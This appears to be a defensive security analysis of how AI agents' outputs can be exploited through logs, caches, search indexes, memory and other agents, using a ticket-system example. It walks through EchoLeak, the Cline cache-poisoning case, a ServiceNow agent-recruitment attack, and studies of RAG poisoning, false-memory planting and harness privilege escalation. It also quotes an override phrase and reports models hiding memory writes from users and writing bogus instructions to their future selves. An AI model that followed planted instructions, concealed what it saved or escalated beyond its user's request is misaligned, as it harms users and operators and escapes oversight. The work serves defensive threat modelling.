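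Lynch and Harang include a diagram of what can happen to a model's output. Besides tool calls and code execution, it shows front-end rendering, conversation history, memory across sessions, delegation to other agents, storage in a database for retrieval, content logging and robotic control. They label the diagram incomplete and warn that developers probably have more "tools" than they think.

Logs are easy to overlook because writing one doesn't seem like an action. But engineers read logs, and so do agents that investigate faults, like the test-sorting agents in Mikhalev's experiments. A log can also leak data. Schneider lists logged tool arguments among the places where an attacker could have an agent put stolen credentials so that the attacker can collect them later. If the ticket application logs every summary in full, the map needs an arrow to the log and arrows from the log to every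 person or agent that can read it.

On code-hosting sites, a comment can start an automated job, so a bot whose only permission is to post comments may be able to set off a build. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes a comment that an attacker posted in January 2026 in a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic. Bargury reads the comment as an attempt to start a build, but the public record doesn't show that it worked. The attacker wrote that comment directly. If a compromised bot wrote one, it would come from the bot's account, and the automation might be more likely to act on it.

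Two other consumers, the software that displays an answer and the cache that stores files between jobs, had central parts in the best-documented cases.

### EchoLeak: a link in an answer

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat history. It could read a great deal but had no tool for sending data to outsiders. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found a way to make it leak data anyway, which they named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the finders' own account. As a map, the attack looks like this:

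```
stranger's email
  → mailbox
  → Copilot, which writes an answer containing an image address
  → chat window, which removes most links but not this kind
  → user's browser, which loads images from approved domains only
  → Microsoft Teams service, on an approved domain, which fetches other addresses
  → attacker's server
```

The attacker sends an email to an employee, who doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot may retrieve the email along with the company's own documents. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many topics, such as leave and onboarding. The email contains instructions to take the most sensitive information available and put it in a web address. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by addressing the email to a human recipient and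 never mentioning AI.

Copilot then writes an answer that contains the address, with the secret inside it. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. At first the researchers needed the employee to click the link. Then they had Copilot present the address as an image, because browsers fetch images automatically.

The browser's content security policy, a list of domains from which the page may load images, should have stopped the request. The researchers searched the approved domains for one that would forward a request. A SharePoint service would do so only after the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams service required no action by the employee.

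The approved list checked only the first destination, and one of the approved destinations forwarded what it received. A careless map would have stopped at the list, which looks like an independent check because ordinary code enforces it and the model can't change it. The analyst also has to trace what the approved destinations do with the output.

The evidence for this path is good because the researchers demonstrated the whole chain on the real product and Microsoft fixed it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the fix, made on Microsoft's own servers, to May 2025 and public disclosure to 11 June. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers, so there is no known case of an attacker using it to steal data.

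The Copilot case also supports rating by permissions to some extent. Anyone reading a list of Copilot's permissions would have put its access to private mail near the top. But they would have expected a wrong answer on an employee's screen rather than a data leak, because the ability to send data out belonged to the browser. The supervisor's screen in the ticket system has the same weakness if it loads images, though the loss would be smaller because the summariser reads only one ticket.

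### Cline: a cache shared with the release job

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a bot that used Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues in the project's GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the bot's prompt.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan disclosed on 9 February 2026 that a stranger could use this bot to reach Cline's published software. The bot had read-only access to the code, permission to write on issues, and one valuable secret, the key for paying Anthropic. It had none of the credentials for publishing Cline, but the maintainers had given it tools for editing files and running shell commands. Because of those tools, it was never a low-privilege component in the full sense, even though it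 held few secrets. A reviewer who looked only at its tools would have had good reason to object to a shell that any stranger could influence.

That reviewer might still have underestimated the damage. GitHub runs such jobs on temporary machines and offers a cache where one job can leave files so later jobs don't have to download them again. Any job in a repository could read and write the cache, even if its configuration never mentioned caching. Cline's nightly release job, which did hold the publishing credentials, loaded software libraries from the same cache.

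An attacker could replace cache entries even though a job can't overwrite an existing entry and the bot had no permission to delete one. In November 2025, GitHub had begun to evict the least recently used entries as soon as a cache exceeded 10 GB, instead of once every 24 hours. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to evict the genuine entries and then save altered ones under the same names. Keeping nightly and production releases apart gave no protection, because the nightly credentials could also publish Cline's production releases.

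A week after the disclosure, someone did publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms much of the path but not every step.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A stranger's issue title reaches the bot's prompt | Cline confirmed it |
| The bot runs the stranger's code | adnanthekhan reproduced it in a copy of the repository, in every attempt |
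| That code replaces files in the shared cache | Cline confirmed that it was possible; failed nightly jobs suggest that it happened |
| The release job loads the files and exposes its credentials | Cline confirmed that it was possible; that it happened is an inference |
| Someone publishes an unauthorised version with a compromised npm credential | Cline confirmed it |

The inference is strong. Bargury recovered the record of a hostile issue opened on 28 January, 12 days before the disclosure. The issue closely followed tests that adnanthekhan had left in public view. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that adnanthekhan associates with a known cache-poisoning tool. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to hold working credentials.

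Nobody has published a record of the credential theft. Bargury couldn't recover the scripts that the hostile issue led to, because their owner had deleted them. StepSecurity found that the bad version came from a user account instead of Cline's usual automated pipeline, which fits a stolen credential but doesn't show where the thief got it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* states that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method.

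Cline had received the report on 1 January but acted only after the public disclosure, when it removed the bot within 30 minutes. It then deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one working, and the intruder used it on 17 February. For about eight hours, anyone who installed the program also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they hadn't asked for. OSV's advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the incident's severity as "low". That rating may fit what the intruder did, but the same credential could have delivered software that steals passwords. The end of the path on a map should therefore be labelled "publishes any code as Cline".

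The search would have found this path only if the analyst had counted files in the cache as part of the bot's output. An analyst who considered only the bot's comments on issues would have found little. *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) reports that GitHub introduced a least-privilege control for the cache in September 2026. This makes the cache easier to notice, because owners can now restrict access that every job used to have by default, and reviewers can look for that access.

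## When the output enters search or memory

An altered file in Cline's cache could do nothing until a later job loaded it. Similarly, a sentence planted in a search index or an assistant's memory is harmless until someone asks a question that retrieves it. The summariser processes a ticket in seconds, but its summary may come up months later, in a case about a different customer, when nobody is thinking about the component that wrote it.

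The delay makes an attack harder because a stored text has to get through several steps before it does any harm, and it can fail at each of them. But the attacker has to plant it only once. If a planted summary comes up in 2% of the refund agent's 500 weekly searches, it reaches ten decisions a week.

### What to ask about a store

When the map leads to a store, the analyst needs to know who may write to it, who reads it, how long entries last and whether it keeps a record of their origin. In the ticket system, the answers might look like this:

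| Question | Search index | Assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who may write to it? | The helpdesk application, which saves every summary | The assistant, which saves whatever seems useful |
| Who reads it? | Staff, the assistant and the refund agent | The assistant, in every session with any member of staff |
| How long do entries last? | As long as the company keeps the ticket | Until someone deletes them |
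| Does it keep their origin? | It keeps a ticket number, but the refund agent sees only the text | No, because the assistant rewrites what it saves |

The access settings give only part of the first answer, since anyone who can file a ticket can influence what the helpdesk application writes. How far the damage spreads depends largely on the second answer. A shared memory passes a false note to everyone, while giving each employee a separate memory would limit the harm to one person.

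### How a planted text reaches an answer

Most assistants that search a company's documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. When someone adds a document, the software splits it into chunks and indexes each one by its word counts, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, or both. When someone asks a question, a program called the retriever scores every chunk by its similarity to the question and passes the top few to the model. To work, a planted text has to enter the index, rank near the top for the question it targets, and sway the answer.

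Outsiders often find the first step hardest. They may have to edit Wikipedia, set up a website and hope that someone collects its pages, or find an insider. In the ticket system, the company does this step for them by indexing every summary automatically.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out the other two steps. They picked questions and false answers in advance, such as that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI, and wrote texts to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition requires the text to be similar enough to the question to be retrieved. The generation condition requires a model to give the false answer when it reads only this text. These conditions can conflict, since a text that just repeats the question ranks high but doesn't contain the false answer. They therefore built each text from two parts, one to match the question and one to support the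 false answer.

They assumed an attacker who could neither read the database nor query the model and who, in the harder version of the test, had no access to the retriever either. They planted five texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. In the harder version, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a standard question set. The size of the database gave little protection because almost none of the clean texts were relevant enough to the question to compete with the planted ones for retrieval.

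The models in that experiment, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now several generations old, so the success rate is dated. Later researchers still use the two conditions to explain why an attack works or fails.

### Weaker and stronger attacks in realistic collections

Several later papers suggest that 97% overstates the danger to a working system. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the system retrieves more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. A dishonest customer might therefore have to file several tickets on the same subject, which somebody could notice. This obstacle may not last, since *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) lists some attacks that need only one document.

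*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two more weaknesses in earlier attacks. Researchers had often tested them on documents so short that the software didn't need to split them into chunks. In longer documents, a chunk boundary can fall in the middle of the planted text, and the fragments then rank lower and are less persuasive. The earlier attacks also assumed that the victim would ask the question in the exact words expected. Even slight rephrasing could halve their effectiveness.

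The same researchers then trained a language model to write better planted texts, rewarding it for texts that ranked well, produced the chosen answer, survived cutting and rewording, and read naturally. The attacker had no access to the target system and practised on substitutes. Under realistic conditions, the trained attack was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier ones at producing false answers and up to six times as effective at biasing opinions. The older attacks had therefore done poorly partly because they were weak, and a company that tested its index with them could be falsely reassured.

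A summariser also changes these odds. A three-sentence summary normally fits into one chunk, so it stays whole where a long planted document would be split. But the summariser rewrites the ticket, and wording that an attacker has tuned to a retriever may not survive the rewriting. The map leaves out this second effect because it assumes that the attacker already controls the summary. An analyst who wants a realistic probability should include it.

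The success of a poisoning attack also depends on the collection being searched. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) lists the collection's realism as a factor, along with the retriever, the number of passages it returns, the chunking and the answering model. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats the collection's subject as the main security variable. A planted summary about a common complaint would probably compete with hundreds of genuine ones, while one about a rare product might have no competition.

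*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) also notes that success rates measured with one attacker can be misleading when several attackers compete over the same question. But in the ticket system, dishonest customers mostly want the same thing. Ten false summaries about generous refunds would reinforce each other, even if the customers behind them had never met.

Success rates can also miss some of the harm. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) examines how a document that resembles the question can push genuine evidence out of the results before the model follows any instruction. The refund agent might then decide without seeing the real policy. *Prevented is Not Protected* tests passages that work only in combination with legitimate evidence. For example, a company's real policy might let customers get a refund for recalled products without returning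 them, and a planted summary might state only that a certain lamp has been recalled. Neither text alone grants a refund for the lamp, so someone checking the entries one at a time could easily approve both.

These experiments show that each step can succeed and which features of the company's own index to examine. The company can't simply copy a published rate onto the map as the index's pass-on probability.

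### Writing a false memory

A search index stores documents largely as they arrive, but an agent with a memory usually decides what to save. Outside text can do harm through memory only if the agent saves it, retrieves it in a later session and then treats it as a fact or an instruction. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how an agent may keep an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference and apply it after the original content is gone.

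*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) reports the most detailed test of all these steps. The researchers built 108 cases, each with a false fact or preference to plant and a later question that should reveal whether planting it had worked. In each case, an agent processed an inbox on a real email server, with ordinary messages and one from the attacker, who could send only that email and got no feedback. To write the attack emails, the researchers used 52 of the cases to train a model against their own copy of a typical agent. They kept the other 56 for the test.

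They separately counted how often the agent wrote the false memory, how often its visible reply did not reveal this, and how often the memory affected its later behaviour. In the foreground, a user asks the agent to check the inbox and reads its reply, whereas in the background a timer starts the agent and the user may see nothing.

| Model and setting | Written | Hidden from the user | Acted on later | All three |
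|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4, foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, foreground | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

Most of the memories the agents wrote also affected what they did later, so getting a memory written was the main obstacle. MiniMax-M2.5 looks safest in the last column only because it tends to print its reasoning where the user can see it. That protection disappears if the staff assistant saves notes from ticket summaries while nobody is watching, and the relevant figures are then those for writing and acting.

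Five attacks simpler than the trained one, which used fixed templates such as an open request to save something silently, failed completely on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. A company that tried only those would conclude that its assistant was safe. The trained attack also worked in 85.7% of background cases when the researchers replaced the agent's memory files with a separate memory database. A detector that screened each email missed about 92% of the malicious ones.

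*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which text enters an agent's memory through a single untrusted tool call, such as reading an email, and stays dormant until the user raises a sensitive topic. The attacker then uses it to steal data. Watching an agent for a day after a suspicious email may therefore miss the attack.

People already try to plant memories in deployed AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) describes links that open an assistant with a pre-filled prompt telling it to remember something. According to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of links in email traffic and found more than 50 examples from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies wanted assistants to recommend them. The counts show how common the attempts are, but not how many assistants remembered anything.

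In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint described a web page with hidden text that names a fake travel agency as the official emergency booking provider. An assistant saves this as a useful fact and recommends the agency a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled. The example illustrates the threat but doesn't estimate its probability. TechRadar's report on Forcepoint's work, *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, also cites MINJA, an earlier academic attack that used ordinary queries to plant records. It succeeded in planting them more than 95% of the time and changed later behaviour more than 70% of the time. According to a January 2026 paper, those figures came from idealised conditions.

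### Rules already in an agent's files

Another July study gives some contrary evidence. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examined two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which keep project rules and user preferences in text files. It reports that outside content rarely made the agents overwrite these files. This finding comes from an initial exploration, and the main experiments did not cover how malicious text gets into the files.

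Zhang's team trained a model to write persuasive emails to personal assistants whose job includes remembering what people send. Gadgil's team informally tried to change files that coding agents seem to treat as privileged, so its result doesn't really contradict Zhang's. The staff assistant in the ticket system looks more like Zhang's case, since its owners want it to learn from tickets.

In their main experiments, Gadgil and colleagues put the malicious rule in the file themselves and then gave the agent an ordinary task. They ran each combination ten times.

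| Model | Add code that prints the user's private key | Install a package version with known flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The rows are more informative than the columns, which aren't directly comparable because each rule was in a different file. The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never obeyed the obviously malicious rule about the key, but they usually obeyed the rule to install the flawed package, which looked like normal project setup. A false rule about refunds would look much more like the package rule than the key rule.

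A model can also refuse a rule without removing it. In sequences of three sessions, Opus 4.7 refused the rule about the key every time, but the rule was still in the file at the end of every sequence. It told the user that the credit card rule looked like an injection and offered to delete it, but usually left the file alone. That is reasonable for an agent that shouldn't edit its owner's files without asking. But if the user ignores the warning, a cheaper model may later read the same file with the rule still in it.

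Sometimes the first session even helps the attack. Haiku 4.5 obeyed the rule about the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones, apparently because it found its own earlier code and took it as the project's normal style. GPT-5.2 never installed the flawed package, but it didn't recognise the rule as malicious and moved it to the most trusted file in the workspace, which the software loads at the start of every session.

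Gadgil and colleagues compare prompt injection through memory with cross-site scripting, an attack in which a website delivers an attacker's code to visitors' browsers. In the reflected form, the code runs only for someone who follows a link the attacker prepared. In the stored form, the website saves the code and serves it to everyone who opens the page. Memory turns prompt injection from a reflected attack into a stored one.

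The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports work by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL in which text spread from agent to agent through persistent prompt files. A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to near zero. It is encouraging that such a small change worked so well, although the trained emails in Zhang's study suggest that attackers will adapt.

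### Outside text under a trusted role

GPT-5.2's change of file matters because of how agents build their prompts. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the software around it, called the harness, must reassemble the prompt each time. The harness collects text from the user, tools, saved notes and other sources, and gives each piece a role. Ye and colleagues showed that models can confuse these roles. Two papers from late summer 2026 found a different fault, in which the harness itself gives outside text a more trusted role.

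He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, call this instruction privilege escalation. They rank the roles in three levels:

tool < user < system

Text escalates when the harness presents it at a higher level than it entered at. For example, an agent might read a stranger's file, which is tool output, and create a scheduled task based on it. When the task comes due, the harness sends the task's text to the model as a user message. Persistent goals work similarly, because the harness resends the goal whenever the agent stops before finishing. Handing a task to a second agent has the same effect, since the second agent receives it as a message from its user.

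In one of their demonstrations, GPT-5.5 refused to follow instructions in a file to start a server with an obvious backdoor. When the file instead led it to delegate the job, a second agent running the same model received the request as a user message and started the server. They repeated this with an automatic reviewer, a model that approves or blocks risky actions. The reviewer rated the action as high risk but approved it on the grounds that the user had explicitly authorised it, although the real user had said nothing about the server.

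The researchers tested six coding harnesses with 13 malicious objectives, such as stealing a key or deleting a database. They left the harmful code in plain view so that an agent could recognise it. They first tried three known attacks in which the text stayed at the tool level.

| How the outside text reached the model | Harnesses tested | Objectives achieved |
|---|---|---|
| As tool output, with the most successful known attack | Six | None on Claude Code, Codex and Kimi; 1 on Qwen Code and OpenCode; 7 on Gemini CLI |
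| As a task for a second agent | The same six | 13 of 13 on each |
| As a scheduled task | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | 13 of 13 on each |
| As a persistent goal | Codex | 13 of 13 |

A score of 13 can include failed attempts, because the researchers allowed up to ten attempts per objective in the experiments with a second agent. Without an automatic reviewer, the success rate per attempt ranged from 31.7% on Claude Code to 100% on Codex. Getting the text to the higher level was harder than getting it to work there, where it succeeded 97.3% of the time on average.

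They also placed text at the system level by having the agent install a customised assistant with instructions the attacker chose. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, carried out none of the 13 objectives when those instructions spelled out the harmful behaviour, but all 13 when they only pointed to a separate script. So a trusted role doesn't make a model obey everything, but it seems to make the model less likely to check.

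These were coding agents that could run commands, working in a project whose files the attacker controlled. A staff assistant that answers questions about tickets has fewer ways to do harm. But if it can set itself reminders or follow-up tasks, a customer's words could come back to it in the same way, as if its user had made the request.

### How many routes there are

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined 12 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, and confirmed 282 sources from which the harnesses take text. They confirmed each source by putting a random string in it and finding that string in the requests to the model. Of these, 183 entered at the system level, the highest level. The same kind of file can also rank differently in different products. For instance, a project's rules file enters as a user message in Codex and Claude Code,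 but as a system message in Cline and OpenClaw.

Besides role, Li and colleagues track a property they call scope. Text with session scope disappears when the agent stops. Text with project scope comes back whenever someone opens the same project, and text with user scope comes back in all of that user's projects. An attacker can gain by raising either role or scope. A false note becomes much more dangerous when it moves from one session to all of a user's projects, even if its role stays the same.

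They then listed every pair of sources in which text could move from a lower role or scope to a higher one, which gave 1,761 candidate paths. To test a path, they put an instruction in the lower source and ran the agent to see whether it would copy the instruction to the higher one. Next, they deleted the original and gave the agent an unrelated task in a new run. With GPT-5.5, the planted instruction reached the model again on 1,315 paths, about three-quarters, and the agent obeyed it on 1,034. The instructions were harmless, such as adding a tag to a reply, so these figures show how many paths are open but don't predict how often a model would do something damaging.

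Some of the sources are easy to overlook. The tested version of Claude Code loaded the project's five most recent commit messages (the short notes programmers attach to changes) at the system level. Gemini CLI loaded the names of files and folders as a user message. A bot that can only write commit messages would normally rate as harmless, yet its text would have gone into the most trusted part of the next Claude Code session on that project.

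OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and the makers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released versions that mitigate the problems. The exact paths will change with each version, so an analyst has to check how the company's current software loads text.

### Summaries that replace an agent's history

When a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can read at once, the harness has a model summarise the work so far and continues with the summary in place of the full history. Developers call this compaction. The agent then has no other account of what its user asked for and what it has already done, so a false statement in the summary is hard to catch. Rated by permissions alone, the summarising step would still look about as harmless as the ticket summariser.

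Unauthorised instructions can enter a model's memory without an outside attacker. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure of 16 September 2026 that some models had written such instructions into their compaction summaries during training. OpenAI found 27 summaries resembling jailbreaks (text meant to get a model past its rules) in one training run of an unreleased model, and at least one bogus instruction changed behaviour later. The number is small and this happened in training, but it shows that a model can act on a false instruction in its own summary. If an attacker's text got into such a summary, the agent would no longer have the original to compare it with.

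An analyst should therefore show compaction on the map as a separate consumer. An arrow straight from "the agent reads the summary" to "the agent pays" omits the step where a customer's claim can become part of the agent's record of its own work.

### Authority acquired after the component has finished

A rating by permissions describes what a component can do while it runs. Stored text can gain authority long afterwards, as in this example from the ticket system:

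1. In March, a customer's ticket leads to a summary stating that small refunds on lamps need no review. The staff assistant reads it and saves a note.
2. From then on, the harness loads the note at the start of every session as part of the user's instructions.
3. In June, the company lets the assistant issue credits of up to $200.

The summariser has the same permissions in June as in March. The assistant's rating goes up in June, and a reviewer will probably look carefully at the new tool but has no reason to read a note from March. The worst harm possible through the memory has risen from bad advice to wrongly issued credits of $200 each, as many as the company's checks allow. A reviewer using Meta's Rule of Two could miss the connection between the note and the tool, because the rule applies to one session at a time.

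A careful reviewer who rates by permissions could count writing to a memory as a powerful permission. That would capture the risk from the assistant but not from the summariser, which has no access to the memory and only writes text that the assistant chooses to keep. The reviewer also couldn't tell how powerful the permission is without knowing which agents load the memory, under which role and with which tools. A rating by consumers collects that information.

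Li and colleagues want vendors to publish a list of every source that a harness loads, with its role and scope. Until vendors do, the analyst has to find these details and write them beside each arrow that leaves a store. A change in the sources, their roles or their scopes, or in the tools of an agent that reads the store, changes the rating of everything that feeds into the store. It also changes the rating of text already there, such as the note from March, which would remain even if the summariser were switched off in June.

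## When other agents act on the output

Many components pass their text straight to another agent, which often has tools that the component lacks. The text can affect that agent in three ways. The agent may read it as content while doing a job that someone else assigned. The text may be a request that the agent's job is to carry out. Or it may be an event that ordinary software watches for and responds to by starting the agent.

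| How the output arrives | Example in the ticket system | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The refund agent reads the summary while deciding a case | Which tools the agent has in that session, and whether it trusts internal documents more than customers' messages |
| Request | The staff assistant reads the summary and asks the refund agent to pay | Whether anything compares the request with what the original user wanted |
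| Event | A rule starts the refund agent when the helpdesk account posts a note beginning "Refund:" | Who can influence what that account posts, and how much of the note goes into the agent's prompt |

In all three cases, the analyst most needs to find out whose authority the receiving agent uses. It may use its own account, the login of whoever started the session, or the authority of the account that posted the message. It seldom has only the authority of the customer who supplied the words. Suppose the refund agent can pay up to $200 when it works alone, but up to $5,000 when the supervisor opens a case, because it then uses the supervisor's login. An analyst who read only the agent's own settings would write $200 on the map, when the agent can pay up to 25 times that amount.

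### Content that an agent reads for someone else

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a small office system in which an attacker could reach private data only through someone else's access rights. An orchestrator agent split each user's request into parts and handed them to a database agent and an email agent. The database had a public table and a private one with employees' Social Security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the person using the system had the right to see it. An attacker without that right could not get the data by asking, however the request was worded, because the software gave the agent no access to the table.

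The attacker instead put an instruction in a text field of the public table and waited:

1. An employee with access to the private table asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in.
2. The database agent reads the planted text and fetches the Social Security numbers, using the employee's access.
3. It returns the numbers to the orchestrator, along with an instruction to send them to a certain address.
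4. The orchestrator passes this on to the email agent, which sends the message.

Naik and colleagues don't specify how the instruction gets into the table, but one possibility they suggest is that it arrives in a customer complaint, which the company's software files automatically.

The researchers ran the attack 3,000 times on each of five models. When the attacker didn't know how the database was laid out, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once every 7 to 9 questions, depending on the size of the database. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked them once every 14 to 20 questions, GPT-4.1 once every 34 to 56, and o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Knowing the layout helped the attacker only a little, but with the smallest database it made o4-mini leak the numbers about once every 500 questions. At that rate, a company where 100 people each ask one question a day would have a leak about every five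 days.

The most useful result for a map is that, when the models were mixed, the leak rate depended on which one was the orchestrator. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the other agents, the system leaked the numbers once every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, so Sonnet 4 no longer recognized it as suspicious. With the roles swapped, a leak took at least 84 questions on average, and in some settings it never happened. Many companies would naturally use a cheap model for routine reading and a strong one to coordinate, which is the worse of the two arrangements.

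Sonnet 4's perfect record did not hold in a version of the system without the email agent. There, the attacker asked for the numbers to be copied into the public table, and Sonnet 4's system complied about once in 78 questions with the smallest database and once in 500 with the largest. Naik and colleagues guess that its training had made it avoid suspicious email addresses in particular.

The form of the text also affects whether an agent acts on it. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attackers who could only plant material in an agent's surroundings succeeded against GPT-5.1 64% of the time in legal work, using forged memos from a law firm's partners, but 18% of the time in finance, using text in web pages. The paper attributes the gap to the agent's readiness to treat some kinds of document as authoritative. A ticket summary looks much more like an internal memo than like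 a web page.

### Requests that agents make of each other

ServiceNow sells software for managing support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published an attack in which one of these agents recruited a more capable one.

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find and call each other without anyone building a workflow. If an agent can't finish a task alone, an orchestrator looks for another suitable agent on the same team. By default, ServiceNow groups agents deployed to the same chat channel into a team and makes them discoverable to each other, so administrators may not know that the team exists. Unless someone configures them differently, the agents also run with the privileges of the user who started the conversation.

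Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One read support tickets, then summarised and categorised them, much like the ticket summariser in this example. The other could read, create and update records in many tables. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's.

This user filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent reading it to first copy the description of a different, confidential ticket into this one, or to look for other agents that could. When the administrator asked the summarising agent to deal with the ticket, the orchestrator brought in the record-management agent, which made the copy with the administrator's authority. The user then opened their own ticket and read the confidential text, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection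 had been on throughout.

With more elaborate prompts, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email records out of the company. The harm depended on what the other agents on the summarising agent's team could do, not on its own tools. A map of the system therefore needs an arrow from each agent to every discoverable agent on its team. Adding an agent that can send email changes the rating of every agent on the team.

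ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated the documentation to make this clearer. That position has some merit, since an administrator who starts an agent presumably wants it to have an administrator's powers, and customers can change the settings. They can put harmless and powerful agents on separate teams, or require a person to approve each use of a powerful tool. AppOmni found that the attack worked only when tools ran without such approval. But the agents were grouped automatically by default, so a customer could create this path without deciding to. The administrator also never asked for a second ticket. AppOmni promotes its own monitoring product in the same article, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but ServiceNow does not dispute what happened.

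An analyst who finds a path like this should check whether the receiving agent, or some code in front of it, has access to the original request. If the request was "Summarise this ticket" and the output asks for a different ticket to be read, a program that had both texts could detect the mismatch. In practice, this comparison is often missing. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), subordinate agents typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without verifying them, and a compromised agent with few privileges can pass instructions upwards or sideways. The attacker needs no access to the channels between agents, because the compromised agent relays the text in its normal messages.

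### Whether models obey other agents too readily

A company might hope that the receiving agent's model would refuse a plainly harmful request. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this with 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave agents access to a Linux terminal and tried to make them install malware in three ways:

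- **Directly:** a user sent the agent a malicious command, with text urging it to run the command immediately.
- **Through a document:** the same text was invisible, white on white, in a document that the agent retrieved to answer an ordinary question.
- **Through another agent:** one agent read that document and passed the command to a second agent, which had the terminal.

The researchers tested each model on six versions of the prompt, running each version up to three times. They counted a model as vulnerable after a single success, so their headline figures are higher than the success rates for individual prompts in the paper's detailed results.

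| Route | Models that installed the malware at least once | Successful pairs of model and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
| Through a document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
| Through another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

Some of the more cautious models changed most when the command came from another agent. Claude 4 Opus installed the malware for one of the six prompts when they were in a document, but for five of the six when another agent passed on the command. A Llama 4 model refused every request in the direct and document tests, then complied with four of the six from an agent. Several models that were very easy to fool with a document did slightly better in the test with two agents, perhaps because the command had to pass through an extra step.

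Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their experiment doesn't quite isolate that trust. In the direct and document tests, the command reached the model surrounded by demands such as "IGNORE EVERYTHING YOU KNOW". The second agent received only the command, and its developers' prompt had told it that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations. It might have obeyed a person as well. Why the second agent obeyed hardly matters for rating a path, because a real attacker would also benefit from a first agent that removes suspicious wording. It matters more to a developer who hopes to solve the problem by telling a model to be wary of other agents.

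The choice of tool mattered more than any model's caution. The researchers repeated the test on three models with a tool that could only run ping, which checks whether another computer responds. Attackers could still add a command after the address in the direct and document tests. In the two-agent test, all three models picked out the address and ignored the rest. But when the tool was find, a file-search program that can also run other commands, the two-agent attack worked on all three models again. An analyst should therefore record what a tool can be made to do rather than rely on its name or purpose.

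Results from 2026 are mixed, and none comes from an exact repeat of this experiment. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injection from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time. Attacks that went on to manipulate the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time but did the most damage per success, since an orchestrator can spread one agent's compromise to the whole system. Because these are success rates, it is fairer to compare them with the 81% in the table than with the 100%.

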